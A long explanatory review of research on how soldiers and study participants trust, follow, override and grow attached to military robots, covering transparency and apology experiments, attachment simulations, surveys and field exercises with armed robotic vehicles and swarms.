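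The estimate that cadets overrode no wrong advice looks odd, since even random overrides would catch some mistakes. They may have ignored mainly the robot's warnings, to save time, and believed it when it said "safe". The estimate also assumes that a "correct" decision meant wearing gear only when it was needed, the definition used in the study of online workers. If wearing unnecessary gear also counted as correct, and all the robot's errors were missed threats, the cadets who were told how confident it was would still have caught at least a quarter of those errors.

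The estimates from online workers are rougher. Anyone who died had to search the town again and may have remembered where the gunmen were. The researchers also dropped 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had a robot that gave explanations. If these were careless people who gave up, dropping them would make explanations look more helpful than they were. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because people who heard two sensor reports did no better than those who heard only a verdict. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the same benefits, but many of its averages are identical to those in the other 2016 paper, so the two seem to share participants and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

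The two-sensor report failed because it gave no advice on what to do. The camera's only fault was missing gunmen, so "no gunmen seen" could mean that the building was safe or that the camera had failed again. The microphone could help people judge which was true. If it picked up hostile talk while the camera detected nobody, the sensible choice was to put on the gear. Transparency improved decisions when it helped people tell the robot's good verdicts from its bad ones. Extra information that didn't help them do this was no better than no explanation.

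When the robot was always right, transparency was less useful because every override was a mistake. Participants followed this robot 93.4% of the time when it gave only its verdict and 87.8% of the time when it also stated its confidence. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but an army might reasonably worry that an honest statement such as "I am 70% sure" will lead people to reject some good advice.

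The cadets did not need to understand the robot to make better decisions, either. They said they understood its reasoning better when it stated its confidence, although the figure contained no information about how the robot reached its verdict. When asked which of the robot's parts needed repair, cadets who heard the confidence figure scored 0.28 out of 1, while those who didn't scored 0.41. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group relied on the figure, while the second had to work out for themselves what was wrong. A unit that has to repair its robot as well as use it might therefore want the sensor reports, even though they did not help people decide any better than the confidence figure did.

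These experiments, unlike the study that showed source data to Israeli personnel, checked people's decisions against known right answers, so the results could show whether people had become better at rejecting bad advice.

### Who keeps following after a mistake?

Gurney and colleagues used data from these missions when they found that early behaviour predicted compliance better than a trust questionnaire. People's decision straight after the robot's first mistake was a better predictor than their first decision. In one of the experiments, 148 online workers searched 45 buildings with a robot that made five mistakes, two of them deadly and three harmless. The first mistake came at the sixth building. People who still followed the robot at the seventh complied about 19 percentage points more in the remaining 38 buildings than people who didn't.

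That one decision, together with the type of explanation the robot gave, accounted for 22% of the variation in later compliance. The questionnaire and the type of explanation together accounted for 10%. The decision after the mistake may partly reflect how the person had already been treating the robot, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mistake.

Despite the robot's mistakes, people tended to comply more as the mission went on, probably because they could see that the robot was right in 40 of the 45 buildings.

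Among the cadets, compliance over the whole first mission did not predict compliance in the other seven. Gurney and colleagues suggest that the small sample or the study's design might be responsible. The design seems a likely reason, because each cadet got a new robot every mission, and compliance changed by ten points depending on whether the robot stated its confidence. How a soldier treats one robot may be a poor predictor of how that soldier will treat another that communicates differently.

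People's ratings of a robot also depend on how well their own decisions turn out. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) compared people who had worked with the same type of robot. The robot's mistakes were scripted, so differences in people's results came from their own choices to follow it or not. In one dataset, after adjusting for how often people followed the robot, those whose share of correct decisions was ten percentage points higher rated its benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated its integrity higher.

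The cadets rated their trust in the robot after each mission, and their missions went better when the robot stated its confidence. Their trust may therefore have risen from 2.99 to 5.07 partly because they had made better decisions, so the ratings don't show that greater trust improved those decisions.

### What one error does to confidence

Julia Wright and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory studied what happens when a robot makes a mistake but explains itself. The robot was the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground vehicle designed to accompany infantry. According to the laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants monitored several simulated teams of soldiers and robots on a training course and assessed each team's robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot occasionally misunderstood a situation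 and did the wrong thing. It always gave the reasons for its actions and their expected outcome, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

When the robot displayed this logic, people still rated it as less reliable after seeing an error, even if it made no more mistakes. Those ratings slowly recovered, but people remained less confident in their own assessments for the rest of the trials. They also reported less trust in the robot than people who never saw it fail, and considered it less intelligent and less safe. Displaying the extra reasoning raised trust only while the robot was collecting or filtering information. The laboratory's announcement omits the number of participants and whether they were soldiers, so it is hard to judge how precise or general these results are.

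A lasting fall in ratings might look like an overreaction to one error, but a sensible observer would show one too. A simple rule for estimating reliability from a short record, which starts by treating every possible level of reliability as equally likely, is

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) / (events + 2)

After ten events, a robot with no errors scores 92% and a robot with one error scores 83%. If neither makes an error after that, they score 95% and 91% after 20 events, and 98% and 95% after 40. The gap narrows but doesn't close, and the participants' ratings followed roughly the same pattern. We would need the actual ratings and the number of events to tell whether people marked the robot down too much.

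The participants only observed and had no advice to follow or reject, so the study measured stated trust and perceived reliability but not compliance. Someone who rated the robot poorly might still have followed it, as the cadets did when it gave only its verdicts. The displayed logic explained why the robot acted as it did, but didn't necessarily show when it was likely to be wrong, which was the purpose of the confidence figure in the building searches.

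### Does it help if the robot apologises?

Admitting errors had no detectable effect on the cadets' compliance or the quality of their decisions. After each mistake, some of the robots said that their assessment had been incorrect and that they would update their algorithms when the team returned to base. When the robot gave only its verdicts, this admission may have slightly raised the trust cadets reported, from 2.86 to 3.13, but the evidence was weak. When the robot also stated its confidence, trust was about 5.1 whether or not it admitted its mistakes.

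The cadets had little reason to value the promise, because the robot was no better for the rest of the mission and they never worked with it again. In the experiment with 45 buildings, every version of the robot revised its decision rules as it went along, but only one told people what it had learned. People complied more with this version than with one that explained only its decisions or one that explained nothing, mainly because they became more willing to go without gear when it said "safe". They also made more correct decisions, but this robot was right most of the time, so following it more often would have had that effect even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

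A robot's apologies have changed how much some people say they trust it. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military personnel recruited through the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Participants watched first-person videos of a search through two abandoned houses. A small drone flew ahead and gave advice on each of three floors.

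On the first floor, the drone's warning was correct. On the second, it said the way was clear, but the searcher then came across a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which didn't explode. For about half the participants, the drone then blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and apologized for putting them in danger. For the others, it said nothing. Participants rated their trust before the mistake, just after it, and again on the third floor, after the drone gave its advice but before they knew whether it was right.

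| Sample | Trust before the mistake (1 to 6) | Just after it | After the next advice | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
| Military personnel | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% |

These averages combine people who heard an apology with people who didn't. Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points with an apology and 0.34 without one. Among military personnel, the apology had no significant effect. A few later told the researchers that soldiers may well say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues suggest that the drone's wording may not have suited military culture.

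That interpretation is plausible but untested. The drone always gave its explanation and expressed regret together, so the experiment couldn't show whether soldiers would have responded to the explanation alone. The team used the combination because their earlier study found it more effective than the alternatives tested. The military sample was also entirely male, while only about half the civilians were men. An effect that is significant in one sample but not in another doesn't prove that the samples differ, particularly with only 30 to 35 people in each group.

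In both samples, people trusted the drone more when it reported how certain it was. Among civilians, this also reduced the loss of trust after the mistake. Their trust just afterwards was 0.43 points higher if the drone had reported being only 70% certain that the way was clear. The corresponding result for military personnel wasn't statistically significant.

Kox and colleagues measured only stated trust, because the searcher in the video went ahead whatever the participant thought. They warn against maximising trust for its own sake, and the apology is an example of why. It gave no sign that anyone had repaired the drone, and a faulty camera is, if anything, a reason to doubt the next "clear". Yet the civilians who heard about the fault regained more trust. If that greater trust carried over into behaviour, the apology would make people accept the drone's reports more often without helping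 them decide when to override it. A stated certainty of 70% at least gives the searcher a reason to slow down.

### An expressive robot that argues badly

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, found that a robot's errors reduced both people's stated trust in it and its influence on their decisions. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them, the robot nodded, gestured and made eye contact, while for the others it said the same things without moving.

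Participants chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings and could change the ranking after hearing the robot's opinion. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, the robot interrupted, went off topic and gave illogical reasons for its choices, and its influence on people's decisions fell by more than half.

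That drop may have come from the robot's worse arguments, which a careful listener should find less convincing, rather than from a wish to punish its bad manners. The errors also came last, when participants might have been tiring of the robot, although Topoglu and colleagues report small, consistent support for their main pattern from further analyses that varied the order.

Accounts of the study disagree about how much the robot's expressiveness mattered. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. In an exploratory analysis,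 they found that activity in brain regions people use to judge others was linked, through the hormone oxytocin, to lower trust and less influence, but only with the expressive robot. The safer conclusion is that expressiveness didn't stop the robot's errors from reducing trust and influence.

The US Air Force's research office funded the experiment, but it bears on military robots only indirectly. The participants were young men with nothing at stake, and no ranking of paintings is correct, so a change of mind couldn't count as a justified or unjustified override. The robot's errors were social, whereas a scout robot is more likely to miss a gunman than to interrupt. The researchers have not yet tested whether an apology would restore the robot's influence. In combat, a robot that keeps interrupting could still be right about a minefield, and this experiment can't show whether soldiers would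 listen to it.

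## Do attachment, appearance and personal differences change how soldiers use a robot?

Soldiers can believe everything a robot reports and still not use it as planned, because they don't want to lose it. Armies buy scout and bomb-disposal robots partly so that an explosion destroys a machine instead of killing a person. An operator who holds the robot back and does the dangerous work by hand defeats that purpose, even without overriding the robot. In 2007, an American colonel stopped a demonstration of a many-legged robot designed to be destroyed while setting off hidden bombs, saying it would be inhumane to continue.

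In a simulation, people were more protective of a robot that had a back story. But in one large survey, most military robot users said they would sacrifice a robot to save a life. A robot's appearance and the operator's attitudes seem to have smaller effects, and researchers have measured these mostly through ratings and reaction times rather than decisions.

### Taking the risk instead of the robot

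Researchers at the US Air Force Academy and the University of South Australia built a game-like simulation called TEAMMATE to test whether sympathy for a robot changes what people do. Earlier experiments had measured sympathy only at the end of a session, so nobody knew whether it had any consequences, according to Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) in *Band of brothers and bolts*. TEAMMATE tracked people's decisions over time. Wen says in a talk about the project, *Band of Brothers…and Bolts*, that the researchers created empathy by giving the robot a back story.

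The University of South Australia (2019) announced that people with a personified robot were 12% less likely than people with an ordinary one to put their robot at risk of destruction. They were also willing to take more risks themselves. Participants who used their robot less, or not at all, achieved about as much as the others but had to work harder, so a commander who looked only at whether the mission succeeded would have missed the problem.

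The 12% figure is hard to interpret. If people sent an ordinary robot into danger 50 times out of 100, "12% less likely" could mean that they sent the personified one 44 times or 38 times. The announcement doesn't specify which, and it doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error. Wen and colleagues call their results preliminary.

Affection may not be the whole explanation, either. In TEAMMATE studies set on a space-mining mission, people answered a robot's requests for help more often and more quickly when the researchers portrayed it as a helpful companion. But people have a reason to keep a helpful robot even if they don't like it. A better test would tell both groups that the robot was equally useful and give only one group a reason to care about it.

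People in those studies also responded more readily when the robot looked more damaged. In combat, this could lead soldiers to move towards a robot just after it was hit.

The story a robot tells about itself can have a similar effect outside the military. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) had 220 people watch a robot get steadily worse at a shopping task while it told a funny, sad or neutral story. The sad story significantly affected people's willingness to help. People with more experience of robots were also more willing to help, so familiarity with robots doesn't necessarily make people indifferent to them.

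Attachment can be useful when nobody needs to sacrifice the robot. The World Economic Forum's *Work with a robot to create a stronger team, a study says* (2019) describes an experiment in which 57 teams, each with two people and two robots, moved water bottles. People performed better when they were strongly emotionally attached to their robots. Some of them may have become attached because the work was going well, just as people in the building searches thought better of a robot when their own decisions turned out well. Even if attachment did improve performance, nobody moving bottles had to choose between a robot's safety and their own.

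It's unclear whether TEAMMATE exaggerates how protective soldiers would be of a robot. People may care more about a robot they can touch. Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* reports that people rated their empathy about 10% higher for a real robot than for a simulated one. But personal risks in a game have no real consequences, and a soldier who could lose a leg has a much better reason to send the robot.

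### What soldiers say about their robots

*Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments* (Kolb, 2012) opens with a story from January 2005. A US Navy bomb-disposal technician walked into a repair shop near Baghdad with a box containing the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, which a bomb had blown to pieces. The head of the shop offered him a new robot, but the technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back. He plainly cared about the robot, but it was still sent to deal with the bomb, and his grief doesn't show that he had ever held it back.

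Kolb, who had been an Army platoon leader, expected soldiers to form emotional bonds with their robots, though weaker ones than with each other. He also expected the bonds to be stronger with ground robots than with aircraft, and stronger in combat than outside it. To test this, he surveyed several hundred military robot users, most of them in the Army.

The service members showed little or no tendency to bond with robots under any conditions. Some were fond of working with the robots, but they saw them as life-saving tools. Most said they wouldn't hesitate to give up a robot to save another service member's life.

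Soldiers had nevertheless given their robots the names of people, cartoon characters and film characters. One photograph in Kolb's dissertation shows a robot named "Johnny Five" inspecting a bomb in Afghanistan. A name seems to be weak evidence of a bond, and Kolb points out that people also name their cars and boats.

The survey may understate attachment. Soldiers might not want to admit in an Army-sponsored study that they would hesitate to sacrifice a machine, and people can't always predict what they will do under fire. The question was also easy, because few people would openly value a robot above a comrade's life. TEAMMATE presented a less obvious choice, since protecting the robot meant extra work and some personal risk. A soldier could take over one of eight dangerous jobs to spare the robot and still truthfully say they would sacrifice it to save a friend.

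The survey is limited because Kolb set out to study autonomous and semi-autonomous machines, but his respondents used ones that a person steered by remote control. A robot that moves only when somebody moves it is easy to think of as a tool. In Kolb's theory, a robot's displays of emotion are also important to bonding, and bomb-disposal robots of that time had none. Soldiers might feel differently about a machine that chooses its own route and talks to them.

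Holding a robot back can also be sensible. At a 2010 presentation, someone posed a dilemma to Kolb in which a squad leader must send either the squad's robot or a soldier into a cave where armed fighters are hiding. The robot has disarmed more than two dozen bombs in six months, and replacing it would take more than 60 days. The soldier is careless and unpopular, and a replacement would arrive within a day.

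The soldier's unpopularity shouldn't count, but the 60 days should. At the robot's past rate, the squad would meet about eight bombs in that time. Suppose that it couldn't avoid them or borrow another robot. Let *h* be the chance that someone dies disarming a bomb by hand, *r* the chance that the fighters destroy the robot, and *j* the chance that they kill the soldier. Holding the robot back saves lives on average only if

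8*hr* > *j*

If *h* is 2% and *r* is 50%, the left side is 8%, so the squad leader should send the robot unless the soldier's chance of dying is below 8%. That seems unlikely in a cave full of armed enemies. Checking an abandoned car might be different. If the robot has a 20% chance of being destroyed and the soldier has a 1% chance of dying, the left side is 3.2% and it makes sense to save the robot for later. An observer who saw only that the squad leader kept the robot back couldn't tell whether the reason was attachment to the robot or a calculation like this one.

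### A robot dog and a tracked vehicle

A robot's appearance made little difference to people's decisions to kill in the drone experiments, but more people followed a humanoid guide robot towards danger than followed a plainer one. Armies are more likely to choose between wheels, tracks and legs than to buy humanoids, and people seem to have feelings about that choice.

An experiment published in 2025 gave 113 American undergraduates an Implicit Association Test comparing two remotely piloted scouting robots that the US Army uses. One, Spot, walks on four legs and looks like a dog, and the other is a tracked ground vehicle. Students sorted pictures of the robots and positive or negative words into two groups as quickly as they could. In some rounds Spot shared a group with the positive words, and in others with the negative ones. The test infers preferences from reaction times, because people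 usually sort faster when the pairing matches their own associations.

The students took an average of 877 milliseconds when Spot was paired with the positive words and the vehicle with the negative ones, and 939 milliseconds when the pairing was reversed. On average, they modestly preferred Spot (a standardised effect of 0.34). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of the students leaned towards Spot and the rest towards the vehicle.

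Before the test, the students filled in two questionnaires, one on negative attitudes towards robots and one on how much power they thought robots should have. Neither predicted who would prefer Spot. The researchers concluded that reaction times can reveal attitudes that people don't report. However, the questionnaires asked about robots in general, for example whether the students would feel uneasy in a job that involved them. Someone who dislikes all robots can still prefer the one that looks like a dog. The obvious comparison would have been to ask the students which of the two robots they liked better.

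The test also measures only relative preference, so it can't show whether students liked Spot or just disliked it less than the vehicle. The students were 18 or 19 on average, and the researchers acknowledge that the students may simply have liked dogs.

The experiment didn't test whether people would rely on Spot more, because the students received no advice from either robot and didn't have to send one anywhere. A soldier who preferred Spot might be quicker to believe its reports but slower to send it towards a bomb. Researchers could test both effects by attributing the same scouting report to each robot, then asking soldiers which one should approach a suspicious package.

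Some evidence suggests that legged robots make people protective. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people watched videos of humans abusing robots and described their reactions. They felt more empathy the more human the robot looked. Many compared a four-legged robot to a defenceless animal or a child, and were disgusted by the people abusing it. They often discussed a six-legged "spider" in technical terms, but many also felt sorry for it and called their reaction irrational. The colonel who stopped the demonstration had seen a many-legged robot damaged on purpose, so his reaction may not have been unusual. Still, abusing a robot for no reason is much easier to condemn than sending one to a bomb so that a person doesn't have to go.

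### Whose attitudes matter, and for which robot?

Differences in how much people trust robots seem to matter more when a robot claims to understand human beings. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, had 118 American students play a soldier scouting for threats ahead of a convoy. At each of 24 stops, the student studied a street for about 20 seconds, then read a robot's verdict on whether it was safe or threatening. Some streets had new buildings and mostly calm people. Others had broken windows, suspicious packages and angry crowds.

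For half the students, the robot based its verdicts on physical evidence, such as chemicals or the outline of a weapon on an X-ray. For the other half, it judged people's emotions and intentions from signs such as breathing, posture and facial temperature. Students never found out whether the robot was right. They rated their confidence in each verdict and their willingness to act on the robot's recommendation, both from 1 to 5.

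On average, students trusted the two kinds of robot about equally. The general attitudes they had reported beforehand predicted trust differently in the two groups. In the table, a correlation of 0 means that an attitude didn't predict trust, and a negative correlation means that people who held it trusted the robot less.

| Attitude before the task | Correlation with trust in the robot that used physical evidence | Correlation with trust in the robot that judged people |
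|---|---|---|
| Intends to rely on robot partners | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Confident in robots that judge people | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Confident in robots that detect physical threats | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Dislikes interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| Thinks a machine either works perfectly or is no good | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The two columns differ significantly only in the top three rows. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the researchers compared many attitudes and each group had only 59 people. When they analysed several attitudes together, the difference between the robots remained significant for confidence in robots that judge people, but not for the general intention to rely on robots.

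Lin and colleagues think that a robot which judges people seems more like a teammate than a tool, so people's feelings about robot teammates affect how they respond to it. People might also rely more on what they already think of robots because a claim about someone's intentions is harder to assess than an X-ray image.

Students' trust depended much more on whether the robot's verdict fitted the scene than on any of these attitudes. Trust averaged about 4 when the robot called a calm street safe or a menacing one dangerous, and about 2.5 when it said the opposite. Students' average ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Confidence in robots had a correlation of 0.42 with trust in the robot that judged people, so a student one standard deviation above the mean in confidence would rate that robot only about 0.4 points higher than a student one standard deviation below the mean.

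The students were sensible to doubt a verdict that didn't fit the scene, but those verdicts can be the most valuable. Suppose a robot detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm at 10% of safe locations. If one in ten calm streets has a threat, a warning there will be right half the time. In a menacing district where 80% of streets have one, a warning will be right 97% of the time. A soldier should be less confident in the warning on the calm street but still act on it, because a 50% chance of a threat is far above the 22% that justified putting on protective gear in the building searches. The warning is less useful on the menacing street, where the soldier would probably have been careful without it.

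The evidence a robot gives for a surprising warning may also affect how much people trust it. When the robot warned of a threat at a bus stop outside ordinary offices, students trusted it more if it cited an X-ray of a weapon than if it cited agitated speech they couldn't hear. There was only one such scene, so its details could explain the difference.

### Men, women and an armed guard

In *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues found that women trusted an armed security robot slightly more than men did. The researchers showed 200 American online workers a two-minute video of a robot at a checkpoint. The robot let two men through but refused a third, who looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again. It warned him and then drove him away with a dazzling strobe light. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

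Women's trust in the robot averaged 3.89 and men's 3.39. The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen woman would trust the robot more than a randomly chosen man would about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Women also rated the robot as more capable and more benevolent, but did not rate its integrity higher.

The setting made a bigger difference than the viewer's sex. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's desire to use such a robot averaged 3.46 for a military installation, 2.57 for a college campus and 2.00 for the home. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did, but the two groups didn't differ in how much they wanted it used for military purposes, or for public purposes overall. Women were more favourable to using it in hospitals and on campuses.

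People may support using a robot on a base without trusting it more there. They may think a military installation needs stronger protection, or expect never to meet the robot themselves. The video also showed only men at the checkpoint, which Gallimore and colleagues suggest could have made the danger more vivid to male viewers. Nobody in the study had to obey the robot, stop it or decide whether to deploy it.

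Sex might matter more under stress, though the evidence is weak. In an Air Force Academy experiment, cadets played a spelling game with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Each misspelled word took away an eighth of the robot's simulated health, and its speech slowed as its health declined. Cadets could stop at any time to protect it. If its health ran out, they heard that Pepper had stopped working and lost all memory of them. Half the cadets played under time pressure.

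Without time pressure, men tended to be more protective than women. Under pressure, men tended to become less protective and women more so. These were only trends, and cadets may have stopped for other reasons, such as boredom or embarrassment at their spelling. If the pattern is real, it complicates Kolb's prediction that combat would strengthen bonds, because stress might strengthen them in some soldiers and weaken them in others.

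### Are the effects large enough to matter?

A soldier's attitudes and sex probably affect trust in a robot much less than the robot's performance does. Lin and colleagues and Gallimore and colleagues both cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which found that performance was the most important influence on trust. Personal characteristics were only weakly related to trust in robots, though few studies had examined them. A later meta-analysis, on automated systems other than robots, found a moderate relationship between personal characteristics and trust.

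The effects are also too small to predict much about an individual. Lin and colleagues suggest that an army could choose operators with moderate attitudes, to screen out people likely to trust robots far too much or too little. Even at a correlation of 0.42, someone with above-average confidence in robots would have only about a 64% chance of showing above-average trust in the robot, compared with 50% by chance. That figure is also for self-reported trust, which doesn't reliably predict whether people will follow a robot.

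Attachment is more worrying because it changed what people did, at least in a game. Suppose soldiers would normally send a robot to do 100 dangerous jobs, but are so attached to it that they do 12 themselves. If each job they do carries a 2% chance of death, on average one soldier will die for about every 400 jobs meant for the robot.

Attachment probably has less effect when a person is obviously in danger. Kolb's respondents had little doubt that they would give up the robot to save another service member's life. Attachment is more likely to influence a soldier when the risk seems small, or when the soldier alone would bear it.

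## What happens when soldiers can take control during exercises?

Soldiers who can take control of a robot during an exercise seem to do so often, but the evidence is mostly the impressions of people who watched them. Researchers have logged takeovers and filmed soldiers at work but have published almost no counts, so it is hard to tell whether soldiers take over at the right moments.

Exercises test conditions that most laboratory tasks leave out. Soldiers on a mission can often step in at any time, have other work to do, and depend on equipment that may break.

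### Swarms that people kept interrupting

In a programme called System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers fighting alongside swarms of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers were in charge of the simulated robots. Once given a mission, a swarm was supposed to organise itself, recognise targets and deal with them. But Breaking Defense (2020) quoted an expert on the programme as saying that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

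Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reports that the delays made units lose to companies with less human involvement. It cites the Breaking Defense article, which doesn't mention any such defeats. The expert in that article only predicts that "we're going to lose" if people slow the AI to human speed, so the claim that units actually lost rests on a second-hand account.

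Neither article defines an interruption. The main example is a person looking at a picture or video of a target before the swarm may fire. That is a required approval, whereas "constantly want to interrupt" suggests that soldiers stepped in when they didn't have to. An army could fix delays from required approvals by changing its rules, but fixing delays from unnecessary interruptions might take training or a better robot.

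The articles also don't include the number of battles or interruptions, the length of the delays or, most importantly, how many interruptions corrected a mistake. The conference organisers let reporters attend only if they didn't name the speakers, which makes the claims harder to check.

The experts objected to frequent intervention because it takes time, needs a connection that an enemy can jam, and limits the AI to tactics that people would think of. Soldiers might intervene less as they got used to the swarms. One panellist recalled spending months in the 1970s checking a new calculator's answers against a slide rule.

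### Is winning faster the right measure?

People check a swarm's targets partly to prevent unlawful killing, but comparing which unit won doesn't measure that benefit. The simulation may also have made checking look less useful than it would be in war. According to Breaking Defense, AI could recognise and deal with targets reliably in a "radically simplified" simulation, but not yet in the real world. Neither article mentions any simulated civilians.

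A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a swarm selects *N* targets and is right about a share *a* of them. As before, let *d* be the chance that a person overrides a wrong choice. Let *k* be the number of civilians each wrongful strike would kill, *r* the amount by which checking raises the chance of defeat, and *L* the number of extra lives a defeat would cost. If the person never rejects a valid target, checking saves lives on balance when

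*N*(1 − *a*)*dk* > *rL*

If the swarm selects 200 targets and is right 98% of the time, it makes four mistakes. If each mistake would kill five civilians, a person who catches three of them saves 15 lives. If defeat would lead to 100 more deaths, checking is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of defeat by less than 15 percentage points. But if the simulated swarm never makes a mistake, checking can't save any lives, so every check looks like a waste of time.

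Commanders must consider the law of war as well as lives saved. The law requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, and they can't skip verification just because it is slow. A fairer simulation would sometimes have the swarm select a civilian target, and would report wrongful strikes as well as victories.

An army that judged its units only by speed and victory would have a reason to remove human oversight even sooner than the pressure of war might lead it to. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned that oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", according to Smithsonian magazine. The strategist Peter Singer cited the precedent of unrestricted submarine warfare, which the United States opposed when Germany used it in the First World War but adopted after Pearl Harbor.

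### An armed robot with a human gunner

In the Army's Wingman programme, a crew in one Humvee controlled a second, armed Humvee with nobody inside. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) describe the crew's roles in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*. The robot's operator could let it follow a planned route or steer it by remote control. Software was designed to detect possible targets and keep the gun pointed at whichever one the gunner selected. The commander authorised each engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger. The crew could therefore override the robot's driving or aiming, but the robot did not make firing decisions.

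One Army crew and one Marine crew tried the vehicles at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. The researchers recorded the crews' comments and the equipment's faults but published no count of how often the operator took over the steering. The gunners had to aim by remote control because the automatic aiming system, which worked in the training simulator, wasn't active on the real vehicle. Both crews had found the automatic system very helpful and wanted it on the real vehicle, so they weren't simply reluctant to let a machine aim.

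Crews sometimes could not take control. The fault log for the four days lists five occasions when a crew lost control of the robot or its gun, or had trouble regaining it. The connection to the vehicle failed twice. The gunner had no control of the weapon just before an engagement on two other occasions, and one crew struggled to regain control after an emergency stop. During a live-fire run, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.

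As a precaution, the gunners routinely disarmed the weapon between targets, which its developers hadn't expected. If a gunner then pressed the switch that let them move the disarmed gun, it unexpectedly tilted sharply upwards. Crew members said they felt unsafe with the weapon because it was unreliable, and that losing the connection damaged their trust. Being allowed to override a robot is of little use if the controls don't work, and experiments in which participants only click on an answer can't reveal this problem.

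### Cadets on a simulated gunnery range

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) tested 24 West Point cadets in pairs on a simulator that ran the Wingman vehicle's software. One cadet managed the robot's movement and could switch between autonomous driving and remote control, while the other managed the gun. A researcher who had been an Army master gunner played the commander, checked each target and gave the order to fire.

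After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair faced five sets of targets that stayed visible for 100 seconds, then five sets that stayed visible for 50. The pairs averaged 61 out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They needed 70 to qualify on an engagement.

The study's software logged each time the cadets took over and how long they relied on the vehicle's autonomy, but the researchers published neither figure. They reported scores, questionnaire results, facial expressions and physiological measurements instead.

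The cadets' average ratings of their readiness, confidence and trust were mostly between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. Trust in the weapon's autonomy was lower, at 4.4 among the gunners and 4.6 among the cadets who managed movement. In the second exercise, pairs that hit targets faster trusted the weapon's autonomy more (a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust).

The researchers call that correlation significant but give a p-value of 0.060, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A correlation that strong among 12 pairs should have a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the figures may be wrong. Even if the link is real, the cadets rated their trust after the exercise, so success may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. In addition, hit time measures how well a pair shot, not whether the pair let the machine help.

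The wristbands were even less informative. The researchers trained an algorithm to tell from the wristband signals whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version used the movement of the gunner's wrist rather than heart rate or sweating, and had a balanced accuracy of 63%, where guessing would score 50%. Signals this weak at detecting when a cadet was fighting were unlikely to reveal a loss of trust in the robot.

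The Army's publicity went further than these results justify. The Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) announced that crew members and AI agents had "demonstrated trust and cohesion". The human participants were cadets, nobody measured whether the software trusted them, and the published results don't show how often the cadets chose to rely on the software.

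### Soldiers who preferred to do it by hand

In a 2020 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers did many tasks manually, even after substantial training on the automated systems. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight formed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner who controlled an armed robotic vehicle from inside a crewed one. The other four ran the crewed vehicles.

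Brewer and colleagues don't report how many tasks the soldiers did manually or how many times they took over from the automation. The finding is an observation about the group and doesn't show whether soldiers stepped in because the robot was making a mistake.

The trust ratings fit that observation. The robots' operators gave their vehicles an average of 1.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability, while the gunners gave 3.5 and 2.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the operators rated their trust in the cameras and related systems at 26, about half the gunners' 51.

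But the low ratings don't prove that distrust made soldiers take over. The robots had technical problems, and engineers had limited their speed in autonomous mode for safety. A soldier who trusted the robot completely might still drive it by remote control to get somewhere faster. The gunners also rated the driving system poorly although they hadn't used it, perhaps because they had heard the operators complain. If so, their ratings weren't independent evidence that the system was bad.

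Three of the four robot crews scored at least 600 out of 700 in live fire, while the least experienced crew scored 299. Soldiers can evidently shoot well with a robot they don't much trust. The crews did so much by hand that their scores are poor evidence of how good the autonomy was.

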